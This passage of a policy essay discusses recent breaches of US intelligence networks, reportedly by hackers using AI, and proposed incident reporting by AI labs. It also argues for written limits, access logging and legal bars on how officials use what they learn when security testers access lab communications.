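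It is still unclear how serious the breaches were. A US official told the Associated Press that the CIA case involved no classified information, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. Business Standard's *China-linked hackers likely used AI to breach sensitive FBI, CIA networks* explains that Artex tries large numbers of known flaws that the target hasn't fixed. The hackers therefore may not have needed a zero-day. If agencies leave known flaws unfixed on their own systems, labs have good reason to hesitate before giving them secrets.

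Most of the useful measures don't require the government to hold a lab's secrets. The agency sends warnings to the lab, and testers can leave their detailed findings at the lab. Incident reports are the main exception. The Super Intelligence Force is considering mandatory reports from AI developers and has until 1 February 2027, 120 days from 4 October 2026, to make recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Clayton has mostly discussed harm that AI systems cause to others. If the duty also covers break-ins at labs, labs should first report who was affected and how urgent the matter is, then provide the technical details after fixing the problem or send them through a classified system.

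A government that protects a lab may also learn things the lab would rather keep private. The NSA is part of the Department of War, which buys AI. A tester who read the lab's chat might see what price the lab would accept for a contract, or what its staff say about military work. IFP proposes going further by placing CAISI staff inside the labs to follow their research and internal use of models. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that few people would object to any one of the June order's cybersecurity measures, but criticises the order's gaps in transparency and accountability.

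Agencies can defend reading a lab's messages during a security test by arguing that a foreign service may already be reading them and will follow no rules. That justifies only limited access. The lab and the agency could agree in writing on what the testers may open, use invented messages wherever possible, and log all access in a system the lab controls. A law could bar officials from using anything they learn for contract talks or unrelated investigations, and require a court order for anything beyond the agreed test. Labs with customers and staff in other countries have a further reason to want these limits published, because those people may worry more about American intelligence than about Chinese intelligence.
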